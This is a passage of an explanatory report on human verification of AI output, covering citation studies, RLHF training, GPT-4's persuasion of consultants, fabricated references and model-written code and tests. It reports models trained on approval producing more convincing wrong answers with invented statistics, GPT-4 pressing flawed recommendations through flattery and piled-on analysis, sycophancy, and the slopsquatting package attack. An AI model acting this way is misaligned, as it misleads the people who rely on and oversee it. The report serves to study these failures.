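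Chanda and colleagues did not randomise the citations, so the study can't establish that the citations caused physicians to abandon right answers. It shows only a correlation between a physician's rating and what the physician did next. Physicians gave their ratings after seeing CORA's answer, and those who already doubted their first choice may have judged the passages more generously. Hard questions could also have led to both uncertain first answers and passages that were easy to misread. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to randomly assign supportive, merely relevant or no citations to the same wrong answer.

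The RSR figures are also based on only 48 responses. The 95% confidence interval runs from 17% to 53% with apparent support and from 79% to 100% without it. The intervals are far apart, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain.

The study also doesn't show that CORA caused the whole rise in accuracy, because no group took a second look at the questions without it. The published counts imply that CORA had given the right answer in 6 of the 23 cases where physicians abandoned a right answer, so incorrect advice can't explain those 6 reversals.

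By the same counts, CORA was right in 87.5% of the 736 responses, so physicians would have scored higher by always accepting its answer. They rejected its correct advice 61 times when their own answer was wrong, and gave up a right answer 17 times when CORA was wrong. A hospital might still worry more about those 17 cases, because the system turned a correct decision into an error.

Checking was easier under these conditions than it usually is at work. Physicians had to judge every cited passage before giving a final answer, and the screen highlighted the relevant sentences. It also hid the names of the guidelines and the textbook, so a source's reputation could not sway them. Physicians who only glance at a footnote, or who recognise a prestigious guideline in it, might be easier to mislead.

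### Training a model on human approval

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They collect people's ratings of answers, build an automatic scorer that imitates those ratings, and train the model to produce answers that score well. If the raters approve answers that look right but are wrong, the training can reward the features that make errors hard to notice.

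Wen and colleagues tested this in 2024 with two small models, one for reading questions and one for programming. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run and check with their own tests.

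The researchers compared each model before and after training on approval. They measured false acceptance (the share of wrong outputs that evaluators considered correct) on problems that the model got wrong both times. For the reading task, they ran the training with two different scorers.

| Task and source of the training signal | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
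| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | +24.1 |
| Reading, preferences from a public chatbot site | 46.7% | 70.2% | +23.5 |
| Programming, passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | +18.3 |

Training barely changed how often the models were correct, but it changed the form of their errors. Before training, an argument for a wrong answer might start by defending one option and end by defending the other, which evaluators easily noticed. After training, the arguments were more consistent and used invented statistics or selective quotations that evaluators found convincing.

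Wrong programs from the original model usually failed an evaluator's first test, while some from the trained model passed all three to five tests. This is unsurprising because Wen and colleagues had found that evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available for each problem. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, which left evaluators more dependent on their tests.

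Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become careless. When the researchers instead rewarded the models for being correct, the models' errors misled evaluators far less often, which is good evidence that the flaw was in the original reward.

The experiment's percentages shouldn't be applied to a specialist using a 2026 model. Each model tested had about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), which is small by current standards. The time limits were also severe, since few people could read one of those passages in three minutes. The evaluators were capable readers and programmers, but the reading task didn't require professional knowledge of a subject. The incentive found in the experiment could still arise wherever developers reward answers that hurried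 reviewers approve.

### What happens when an expert challenges the answer

An expert who doubts an answer may ask the model to justify it, or may point out a mistake. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study by Randazzo and colleagues in which 72 Boston Consulting Group consultants tried to validate GPT-4's output. The consultants had to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive tactics in the model's replies.

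Skills4Good AI's *Is AI Persuasion Bombing You* reports 132 validation attempts. That article and Stackpole's *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (2026) both describe a study of 244 consultants, so the 72 consultants are apparently those who challenged the model.

The consultants checked facts, exposed inconsistencies or argued for an alternative, according to a summary by State of AI. The researchers sorted GPT-4's replies into 14 tactics under three headings from classical rhetoric:

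- ethos, or appeals to credibility, such as apologising for an error while calling it minor, or displaying calculations
- logos, or appeals to logic, such as adding comparisons and precise figures that favour the original conclusion
- pathos, or appeals to emotion, such as praising the consultant or describing the work as a partnership

When consultants challenged GPT-4's recommendation, it first added supporting statistics. As they persisted, it responded with apologies, flattery and assurances of effort, then with a wider mix of tactics, but its conclusion stayed the same. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output* adds that the model produced large volumes of data and analysis that nobody had requested. In conversations like these, experts who ask for more justification get more material to check.

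The classification can't always distinguish persuasion from an ordinary answer. If a consultant asks how GPT-4 reached a figure, the model should show its calculation, but the classification can count that as an appeal to credibility. A model might also use many of the same tactics to defend a correct recommendation.

The study also doesn't estimate how much the tactics influenced people. It observed consultants using GPT-4 but did not randomly assign some of them a version that replied neutrally, so it can't show how many would have rejected a wrong recommendation if the replies had been neutral.

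A larger experiment, which seems to have used the same business case, compared 758 consultants with and without GPT-4. Westenberg reports in *Heretics for Hire* that 84.5% of those without it reached the right answer, while 60% to 71% of those with it did, depending on the group. Access to the model evidently hurt performance on this task. The gap doesn't isolate the effect of persuasion, though, because consultants who accepted the model's first answer without challenging it would also contribute to the gap.

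Downes (2026) objects that GPT-4 dates from 2023 and doubts that the business case has a correct answer. The first objection is a good reason not to assume that current models reply in the same way. The second is weaker, because the case's designers made the financial data support one conclusion and the interview notes the opposite, and most consultants working without the model reached the intended answer.

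A model can also give up a correct answer because the user disagrees, which researchers call sycophancy. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) tests both whether models accept valid corrections and whether misleading arguments change their answers. Sycophancy is a particular problem for an expert who has misremembered a fact, because the model's agreement looks like independent confirmation of an error the expert supplied.

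Whether a model keeps or withdraws an answer when challenged may reveal little about whether the answer is right. Suppose a user challenges 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and the model withdraws 10 of the wrong answers (50%) and 32 of the right ones (40%). Only 24% of the withdrawn answers were wrong, compared with 17% of those it kept. The withdrawal rates are invented, but the same problem arises whenever a model withdraws right and wrong answers at similar rates. Walsh recommends that employees check facts outside the chat.

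## Why checks are skipped, even cheap ones

Looking up a fact outside the chat takes time, and most lookups only confirm that the model was right. Readers therefore have to choose what to check, and some of the checks they skip wouldn't have been worth the effort. But they also skip checks that are quick and need little expertise. The clearest case is fabricated references, thousands of which have appeared in scientific papers and court filings even though a search for the title usually exposes them.

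### When a check is worth its cost

A check is worth making when its expected benefit exceeds its cost:

p × q × L > C

Here p is the chance of an error, q is the chance that the check finds it, L is the loss avoided by finding it, and C is the time the check takes. Suppose an analyst uses a model to write market summaries, and 2% of them contain an error. A check finds 80% of errors, and each missed error leads to 30 hours of rework. The expected saving per summary is 0.02 × 0.8 × 30 = 0.48 hours, which justifies up to about 29 minutes of checking. If a better model makes errors in only 0.2% of summaries, the same check is justified only if it takes less than 3 minutes.

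It can therefore be rational to check a better model less, and its errors are then more likely to go undetected. Suppose the check takes 10 minutes, which makes it worthwhile only if the error rate is above about 0.7%. With the old model, the analyst catches 16 of the 20 errors in 1,000 summaries and misses 4. A new model with an error rate of 0.6% makes only 6 errors, but the analyst now has no reason to check and misses all 6, which is 2 more than with the old model.

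The analyst was still right to stop checking. Without checks, the new model's errors took up 180 hours, while checking its summaries would have brought the total to 203. With the old model, checking took 167 hours and the missed errors took up another 120, for a total of 287.

This reasoning depends on the size of the loss. At an error rate of 0.2%, an error as harmful as losing 3,000 hours of work would justify almost 5 hours of checking, so a hospital can't drop its checks on drug doses just because a model has improved. Readers also seldom know p, and the formula leaves out the time they spend on false alarms.

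The person who checks may not bear the loss, either. If the analyst's client bears 90% of it, the analyst gains less than 3 minutes from a check that is worth 29 minutes to the two of them. The analyst's incentive to check falls as much as if the model made a tenth as many errors, even though the number of errors stays the same.

### Limits of attention

Readers who check may still miss errors, and their attention affects q. Automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice and discount evidence against it, can lead people to act on wrong advice or overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it. Complacency, a related problem, is the tendency to monitor a system less closely because it usually works.

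*Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 126 professionals at a hospital in Timișoara, Romania, of whom 56 used generative AI at least weekly for clinical documents. These users estimated that they checked 70% of its output line by line, though this self-reported figure may be too high, and 36 of them had encountered an error that could have affected a patient's care. Users who trusted AI output more tended to check less of it, with a modest correlation of −0.31. People who expect few errors have less reason to look for them, but checking rarely could also keep trust high, since people who do so see fewer errors.

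Research on visual search suggests that rarity itself makes errors harder to catch. When Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate of people searching for targets rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Training doesn't remove this low-prevalence effect, which studies cited in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* found in radiologists and airport security officers.

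A higher miss rate doesn't necessarily mean more misses. At Wolfe's rates, searchers viewing 1,000 images would miss 35 of 500 targets at 50% prevalence and 3 of 10 at 1% prevalence.

Searchers may miss rare targets because they require stronger evidence before reporting one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) examined this shift in a meta-analysis, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. Searchers may also miss rare targets because they stop paying attention. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied this explanation with 60 members of the public, who searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials.

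The effect is hard to reduce. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, summarised in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Slowing people's responses didn't help, nor did having two people search together. Detection improved only when the researchers inserted bursts of trials with frequent targets and gave people feedback. This also increased false alarms, as a lower criterion would. Rewards can help people find rare targets, but *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that prevalence had a stronger influence than reward when the two conflicted.

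These experiments used images, so applying them to text is an inference. Airport screeners search each bag for known kinds of object, while someone reading a draft may not know what form an error will take and is usually reading for another purpose. Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh found a similar effect of rarity in the Moses illusion, so rare errors are probably missed more often in text too, but we have no reason to expect the same miss rates.

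### When reporting an error creates more work

Some workflows make it easier to accept an output than to reject it. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), cited in the International AI Safety Report 2026, tested how this affects review in an experiment with 2,784 online workers. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas emissions figure supposedly from an AI system, and had to decide whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves to control the errors.

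Half of the participants had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion, while the others only had to reject it. The researchers also varied whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong, and offered half of the participants a chance at a bonus. They then scored everyone on the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong suggestion.

Participants who had to supply the correct value rejected fewer suggestions. They missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms, and they were 68% accurate, compared with 66% for the others. After Beck and colleagues adjusted for participants' characteristics, the two groups were about equally accurate. The extra work therefore seems to have made people require stronger evidence before rejecting a suggestion, without making them less accurate overall.

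The bonus had no clear effect on performance. It was only £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of participants, so the result is weak evidence of what people would do if they could lose their job over an error. Starting with three correct suggestions also made no clear difference. Three may be too few to make anyone complacent, especially when more than half of the next seven are wrong.

Participants with a more favourable view of AI missed more errors. The researchers measured this attitude a week before the task, in a survey that fewer than half of the participants took. They didn't vary the attitude experimentally, so people who distrust AI may differ in other ways that make them better reviewers.

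Detection also depended on the type of error. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or emissions category, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules for which emissions count. The task needed no specialist training, and people who know emissions reporting would probably do better on the last type. Overall accuracy was modest, given that someone who rejected every suggestion would have scored 57%. The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show whether the suggestions helped or hurt.

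### Fabricated references in science

Searching for a paper's title requires no knowledge of emissions rules or any other subject. Recognising a fake without a search is much harder. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), an analysis of papers at computational linguistics conferences, describes manual detection as nearly infeasible when a citation falls outside the reviewer's area. Familiar names may also mislead specialists. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that real researchers named in fabricated references tend to be prominent, with 68.8% more publications than those named in comparable real references.

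Maxim Topaz, a Columbia University researcher who has studied AI for 15 years, nearly published a fabricated reference. He told CBS News that an AI app he was using to polish a paper had inserted it (*AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*). The reference passed several layers of peer review before an editor noticed it. An author who asks for better wording has little reason to suspect a new entry in the reference list, so even someone who would check references a model supplied could miss it.

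The incident led Topaz to search for similar cases in published research. Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026) audited 2.47 million biomedical papers published from January 2023 to February 2026 and reported the results in *Fabricated citations*, a letter to *The Lancet*. Their software compared each reference with the database record for its identifier. When a title didn't match, the software searched for it in four databases. They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. About one in 2,828 papers from 2023 contained at least one, compared with one in 277 from the first seven weeks of 2026.

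Computer science has the same problem. *HalluCitation Matters* counts 20 papers with fabricated references in 2024 (about 0.28% of papers) and 275 in 2025 (about 2.59%) at the conferences it covers. Papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, also contained them, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*. GPTZero, which sells AI-text detection software, announced 100 new hallucinations in those papers, in a report that Zhao and colleagues cite. Reviewers at such a conference know better than most people that models invent references, but this knowledge helps only if someone searches for the titles.

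### Why two audits reached such different totals

Zhao and colleagues estimated that papers in four repositories would contain 146,932 fabricated references in 2025, about 36 times the total that Topaz and colleagues found in more than three years. The repositories were arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, where researchers post papers before or without peer review, and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles.

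| | Topaz and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | Open-access articles in PubMed Central | arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and a 10% sample of PubMed Central |
| Period of the total | January 2023 to February 2026 | 2025, with the last months projected |
| References checked | Those with a PubMed identifier | All that appeared to be academic |
| Method | Identify individual fabrications | Estimate the rise in unmatched references since the arrival of language models |
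| Total | 4,046 | 146,932 |

The extra repositories explain only a small part of the gap. For PubMed Central alone, Zhao and colleagues estimated 8,140 fabricated references in August 2025, twice as many as Topaz and colleagues found there in their entire audit.

The audit's reliance on identifiers probably matters more. PubMed gives each paper it indexes a number, and Topaz and colleagues checked only references that carried one. An invented paper has no number of its own, so many fabricated references probably fell outside the audit. The researchers excluded 28.5 million references for this reason and describe them as mostly websites, books and reports. But if 1% of those were fabricated, the audit would have missed 285,000 fabricated references.

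Zhao and colleagues estimate how many references are fake from the increase in the rate of unmatched references since language models came into wide use, without judging each reference individually. They subtract the earlier rate because some references already failed to match due to formatting problems or gaps in the databases. This method can capture fabrications that have no identifier, but the estimate would be too high if authors had also begun to cite more real works that the databases don't cover.

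In a sample of 500 entries, reviewers found that 91% of the references flagged by Topaz's system were fabricated. The researchers didn't measure how many fabrications the system missed, so their total is best read as a rough minimum. The estimate by Zhao and colleagues is probably a better guide to the scale of the problem, though it is less certain.

Neither method can establish how each reference came about. Topaz and colleagues mention deliberate misconduct and paper mills (businesses that produce papers for sale) as other possible sources. Zhao and colleagues found more fabricated references in papers whose wording suggested heavier use of a language model. This supports the link to AI but doesn't prove it in any one case.

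### Why authors and reviewers don't look

For an author, checking a reference takes little time compared with the risk. Zhao and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 to 2025 in which models fabricated between 19.9% and 91.4% of the references they supplied. Suppose a model fabricates 20% of its references, and a one-minute search exposes 95% of the fabrications. The search is worth making if a fabricated reference would lose the author more than about 5 minutes. Authors who skip it must think the risk is much lower, expect to lose almost nothing if someone finds out, or not know that the model added a reference.

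A peer reviewer who checks a reference is even less likely to find a fake. Zhao and colleagues estimated that 0.27% of references in PubMed Central papers were fabricated in August 2025. At that rate, a reviewer would need about six hours of one-minute searches to find one. The rate may be higher in manuscripts that journals haven't yet screened, but reviewers are usually unpaid and lose little if they miss a fake.

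Spot checks often miss fabricated references, because most affected papers mix a few of them with many real ones. If one of 50 references is fake, a reviewer who looks up 5 at random has a 10% chance of finding it. A search can also give false reassurance. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that match no real publication and exist only because other papers cite them. To be sure a paper exists, the reviewer has to find the paper itself.

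### When everyone expects someone else to check

Several people usually handle a manuscript before publication, and each may count on the others to check it. In the earlier example, the analyst's check was worth 29 minutes. If two colleagues will also check the summary, and each independently catches 80% of errors, only 4% of errors will get past both. The analyst's own check is then worth just over a minute, but if all three skip their checks for this reason, the summary goes unchecked.

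Topaz told ThePrint that "most people assume someone is checking". At the time of his audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the papers with fabricated references, according to the University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references in nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical articles*. Many publishers may not have known about the fabrications before the audit, so the figure doesn't show that they ignored them.

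Diluted responsibility among coauthors doesn't fit the data well. It should lead to more fabricated references in papers by larger teams, but Zhao and colleagues found the highest rates in papers by one author or a small team. Larger teams may have more experienced members, or they may be more likely to include one person who checks. Authors could still leave the checking to reviewers, while reviewers assume that authors have done it.

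In a commentary published with the *Lancet* letter, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara argue that authors should be accountable for the whole manuscript, including its references. One practical reason is that authors usually know which references came from a model and can check those first. The Decoder reports that arXiv now threatens authors with a one-year ban for unchecked model output, so missing a fake reference has more serious consequences for the person best placed to find it.

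Editors can also introduce faulty references. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes an editorial coauthored by the editors of a higher education journal, in which at least 9 of the 31 references did not exist or had the wrong journal or authors.

### Fabricated citations in law and consulting

Legal work has a safeguard that most scientific papers lack, an opposing side that benefits from finding mistakes. In April 2026, a senior prosecutor in England decided to continue prosecuting a child, and her written record of the decision cited a nonexistent case three times. The chief prosecutor confirmed her decision six days later. The child's lawyers found the error after they received the record in October, according to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026). The High Court called the prosecutor's explanation unsatisfactory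 but ruled that the error didn't affect the outcome. *The Guardian* understands that the citation came from an AI answer generated during an internet search.

Courts have made similar mistakes. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a Mississippi federal judge's order that cited a nonexistent appeal decision and attributed statements to fictitious people. A law clerk had used a generative AI tool, and the judge said the court should never have filed the draft. An appeals court later removed the judge from the case.

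Damien Charlotin, a French legal researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with hallucinated material. It had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Vaquill AI (2026), which sells legal data, counted 1,492 US entries in October, of which 885 involved people without a lawyer and 587 involved lawyers. Most of the US cases therefore provide little evidence of how well professionals check their work.

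The number of cases per quarter fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 and then 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin credits this mainly to better models and tools, but it may also reflect a change in the type of error. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* cites an analysis of 3,609 errors in which 53% were invented citations, 26% misrepresented a real case and 20% were false quotations. If models now invent fewer cases but still misdescribe real ones, the remaining errors take longer to check and may reach the database less often.

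Hale (2026), in *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full*, reports that a publication by KPMG, one of the world's largest accounting and consulting firms, also contained AI hallucinations. There may be no opponent to challenge the sources in such a report, and clients may assume that the firm has already checked them.

### Published cases can't give a detection rate

All of these totals count errors that got past at least one check. To calculate a detection rate, researchers would also need to know how many errors people caught and removed beforehand. Topaz's audit would have found the same fabricated references in published papers whether authors and reviewers had already removed 400 others (about 9% of the total) or 400,000 (99%).

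The court database has the same limitation. Charlotin says it doesn't cover all fake citations or all uses of AI in filings. It leaves out fakes that lawyers removed before filing and fakes that nobody challenged, so a rising count could reflect more use of AI or better detection by courts.

Zhao and colleagues come closer to measuring a detection rate because they could compare papers before and after some of the checks. They estimate that 78.8% of fabricated references submitted to arXiv pass its moderation, although moderators don't set out to check reference lists. They also traced 2,241 bioRxiv papers with unmatched references to the versions later published in journals. Those versions kept 85.3% of the unmatched references, so editing and peer review evidently removed few of them. But this comparison leaves out papers that journals rejected, perhaps because of their references, and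 any bad references that authors caught before posting. Some of the 14.7% that disappeared may have been removed for unrelated reasons, such as cuts to the surrounding text.

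## Judging code and tests that a model wrote

Anyone can run program code, which makes it look easier to check than a clinical note or a reference list. But each run tests only one set of inputs, which someone has to choose. Suppose a discount should apply to orders of £100 or more, and the model's code applies it only above £100. The program gives the right price for orders of £99 and £101, so only a test with an order of exactly £100 exposes the mistake. If the model also writes the tests, it may leave that order out or include it with the wrong expected price.

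### Errors that stop a program and errors that don't

If a program calls a function that doesn't exist, it stops with a message that usually identifies the line. But a wrong boundary or a misread requirement produces a wrong result that looks like any other result. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2025), a review since updated to cover 126 studies, describes a survey of 34 software practitioners and researchers who used language models. They found syntax errors the easiest to fix. Misunderstood requirements and omitted edge cases (unusual inputs that the program should handle) were among the hardest to diagnose.

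Even an error that crashes the program can go unnoticed until an input triggers it. In one of the review's examples, a function should check whether a table's labels are all lowercase or all uppercase. The generated code crashes if the first label is a number, because it tries to test whether the number is lowercase. A programmer who tests the function only with words won't see the crash.

For *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) gave 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, to an early version of ChatGPT based on GPT-3.5. They found incorrect information in 52% of the answers. The syntax was correct in 98% of the code examples, but many had faulty logic or used library functions wrongly. Misunderstanding the question was a common cause of wrong answers. For example, when one person asked why a web page didn't show its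 file-upload control, ChatGPT's answer discussed file paths.

Twelve programmers then compared some of ChatGPT's answers with human ones, and they missed 39% of the wrong answers. All 12 had tried out code from at least one answer, but they often missed errors when checking meant running code in a full programming environment or reading long documentation. Seven said that ChatGPT's clear, thorough explanations had misled them.

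Six participants blamed their lack of expertise for overlooking wrong answers, but Kabir and colleagues found no significant link between knowing the topic and overlooking a wrong answer. With only 56 pairs of ratings, the study could have missed a weak or moderate link. The 52% error rate comes from an older model, and newer models may make errors that are easier or harder to spot.

### Can programmers judge a model's assertions?

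Reading a whole program takes time, so some researchers propose that programmers instead review short statements of what it should do. One such statement is an assertion, a line of code that states a condition and stops the program if the condition is false. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested how well programmers judge assertions that a language model wrote.

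One function in the experiment takes two lists and returns the elements they share, sorted and without repeats. The first line below gives two lists and the correct result. The other two lines are model-written assertions from the experiment, with shorter variable names.

```
a, b, ret = [1, 1, 2], [1, 4], [1]
assert all(x in a and x in b for x in ret) and ret == sorted(set(ret))
assert ret == sorted([x for x in a if x in b and ret.count(x) == 1])
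```

The first assertion checks that every element of the result appears in both lists and that the result is sorted without repeats. The result [1] passes. The second assertion builds its own version of the result from list a and compares the two. Its last condition seems to remove repeats, but it counts them in the result instead of in list a, so the assertion builds [1, 1] and rejects the correct answer, [1]. In the experiment, 92% of participants who saw the first assertion recognised it as correct, but only 10% of those who saw the second recognised it as wrong.

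Kaufman and Murali kept data from 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers. The study used 26 short functions, each with one correct and one incorrect assertion written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. In an online survey, each participant received ten function–assertion pairs, with instructions to assume that the function was correct. They judged whether the assertion was correct and rated their confidence from 0 to 5. Each assertion received only about 14 judgements on average, so the percentages for a single function are rough.

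Overall, participants accurately judged 74% of the correct assertions and 49% of the incorrect ones. Their average confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong, so a team couldn't use it to decide which judgements to recheck.

Participants rejected 49% of the incorrect assertions but only 26% of the correct ones, so they weren't just guessing. These rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.6, which means they had a weak ability to tell the two kinds apart, and a criterion (c) of about 0.3, which means they leaned towards accepting. With the same sensitivity and no such leaning, they would have judged about 62% of each kind correctly. This calculation pools all the participants, who surely differed.

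Participants spent an average of 123 seconds on incorrect assertions that they rejected and 97 seconds on those that they accepted. People who suspect an error may take extra time to confirm it, so this difference doesn't prove that spending longer would help. A follow-up study, in which ten other programmers thought aloud while judging five assertions each, supports this explanation. They judged an assertion wrong in 29 cases. In 18 of these, they worked through an example that made it fail, 14 times to confirm an earlier suspicion.

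The ten programmers often compared the assertion with the function's description one condition at a time. This works well when the assertion leaves out a stated requirement, such as that all inputs must be whole numbers. It works less well for the example above, where the faulty condition appears to match the requirement for no repeats. Eleven of the programmers' 50 judgements were wrong. Of the 12 judgements that involved intuition, 7 were wrong, compared with 4 of the other 38. The programmers may have turned to intuition when an assertion was hard, so the intuition itself may not have caused the errors.

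In the main experiment, some assertions came with a plain-language explanation. Kaufman and Murali had expected explanations to help, but even accurate ones made no significant difference compared with having none. Explanations that left out one of the assertion's conditions led to lower accuracy than accurate explanations did, and they raised average confidence from 3.99 with no explanation to 4.25. An accurate explanation of a wrong assertion describes the wrong condition, so the reader still has to compare it with what the function should do.

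The researchers found no evidence that programming experience, Python skill, practice with assertions or use of language models predicted accuracy. The analysis was exploratory, and it provides little evidence about programmers with decades of practice because most participants had between one and ten years of experience.

### Tests that repeat the code's mistake

An incorrect assertion that rejects a correct result alerts the programmer to a problem, but if the code contains the same mistake as the assertion, there may be no warning. Kaufman and Murali give the example of a function that should report whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a chosen threshold. The model's assertion compares only numbers with different values, so it skips the pair in [2.0, 2.0], even though those numbers are zero apart.

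Suppose the model writes the function with the same misreading. The function then wrongly returns False for this list, and the assertion passes. A correct function returns True and fails the assertion, so a programmer who trusts the assertion could replace correct code with incorrect code. The assertion also checks nothing when the function returns False, so a function that always returned False would always pass.

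Adding more tests doesn't help if they all share the code's mistake. Suppose 100 programs each have a fault, and the tests expose 80% of the faults they don't share. If the tests share none of the faults, 20 faulty programs pass. If they share half, all 50 of those programs pass along with 10 of the others, for a total of 60. These numbers are invented, and a real rate would depend on how often a model makes the same mistake in the code and its tests.

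The risk is probably greatest when someone asks a model to write tests for existing code, because the model may work out the expected results from the code instead of the requirement. A person can avoid this by writing down the expected results before looking at the code. Programmers who write their own tests can still miss errors, as some evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment did, and their tests can be wrong. Gao and colleagues cite a study that found incorrect test cases and faulty reference solutions in HumanEval, the widely used set of programming problems that supplied the functions for the assertions experiment.

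### Debugging with a program prover

A program prover can check code without test cases. It uses mathematical methods to establish whether the code meets a written specification for every permitted input. The specification may include preconditions, which callers must ensure are true before a piece of code runs, and postconditions, which must be true afterwards.

In *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (Huang, Mustafin and colleagues, 2025), 25 programmers had up to two hours to repair nine short programs in Eiffel, a language with built-in support for specifications. All could submit repairs to a prover as often as they liked. Ten could also consult GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and the other 15 had no AI help.

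The group without the model solved more tasks and submitted fewer incorrect repairs. Nobody with the model solved the hardest task, a faulty search for the first occurrence of a value in a sorted list. Less experienced programmers did much better with the model, while those with at least five years of programming experience did somewhat better without it. People with long experience of Eiffel itself also seemed to benefit, but that pattern was less clear.

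Some participants fell into what Huang and colleagues call a hallucination loop. The model proposed a plausible but wrong repair, the prover rejected it, and the participant kept trying variations without understanding why they failed. The prover detected every failed repair, but the participants didn't recognise that the whole approach was wrong. In one session on the hardest task, the model's reply included the right repair among several irrelevant suggestions, but the participant tried them one by one and gave up before reaching it.

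Experienced programmers sent about 5 prompts on average, compared with 25 for the others. The researchers take this as a sign that experienced programmers found useful advice faster, though these programmers may also have needed less advice.

The groups were far too small to show who benefits from a model. Only 10 people had the model, and dividing them by experience left a handful in each subgroup, so Huang and colleagues avoided detailed statistical analysis. They had randomly assigned 14 people to the model, but 4 didn't take part, while all 15 in the other group did. If people had dropped out at random, all 4 would have come from the model group only about 4% of the time, so the two groups may have differed in more than access to the model. The model was also weak in Eiffel, and programmers using a current model in a common language might do much better.

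### Invented package names

Most programs rely on packages, ready-made code that programmers download from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Models sometimes name packages that don't exist. The error is easy to notice as long as nobody has registered the name, because the installation fails. But anyone can register an unused name, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads. If an attacker publishes malicious code under an invented name, the next programmer who follows the model's instructions will install it without seeing an error. Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting.

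*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) measured how often models invent package names. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same programming questions to newer models.

| | Spracklen and colleagues | Churilov |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 16, from 2023 and 2024 | 5, from October 2025 to March 2026 |
| Code samples | 576,000 | 199,840 |
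| Invented names, as a share of package mentions | 5.2% on average for commercial models, 21.7% for open ones | 3.6% to 5.0% |

The best newer model was no better than the best one from 2024, which had a rate of 3.59%. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model among the newer five, no longer stood out, with a rate of 4.8%. Small models can still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that eight models, some very small, invented 24.7% of the Python packages they named. Retrieval, which gives a model relevant information to consult, reduced this to 11.5%.

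Attackers benefit when models invent the same package names repeatedly. According to Root.cz's *Pětina balíčků nabízených AI neexistuje. Útočníci je vytvoří a doplní malwarem*, 43% of the invented names in the 2024 experiment came back in all ten runs of the same question. Churilov found 104 names that all five newer models invented, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' products.

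People install packages under names that models invented. In early 2024, the security researcher Bar Lanyado published a harmless package under one such name, huggingface-cli, which models had repeatedly produced. Willison reports in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* that it was downloaded 30,000 times in three months, though automated systems may account for some of the downloads.

People seem to register few of the package names that models invent. Churilov found that people had registered 25 of 2,282 invented names within about six months. At least one of the 25 carried malware, but researchers and defenders also register names to keep them from attackers. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

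Checking that a package exists is a poor defence, since the attack depends on the package existing. An existing package may also be harmless but wrong for the job. *Slopsquatting* (Schipper, 2026) describes a model recommending "tabula" for extracting tables from PDF files. The PyPI package with that name formats text tables and has had no release since 2012. The right package is tabula-py. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) reports that half of the names its detector flagged already existed on PyPI, as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. To catch these, a programmer has to check who published the package and what it does.

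A correct name can also look invented. For example, Python programmers install a package called PyYAML but import it as "yaml". Churilov originally counted many such names as hallucinations. Removing them and other mistaken entries lowered every model's measured hallucination rate by about a fifth.

### What each check leaves to judgement

Programmers can combine several kinds of check, each of which leaves something open.

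| Check | What it can catch | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Running the program | Crashes and visibly wrong results on the inputs tried | All other inputs |
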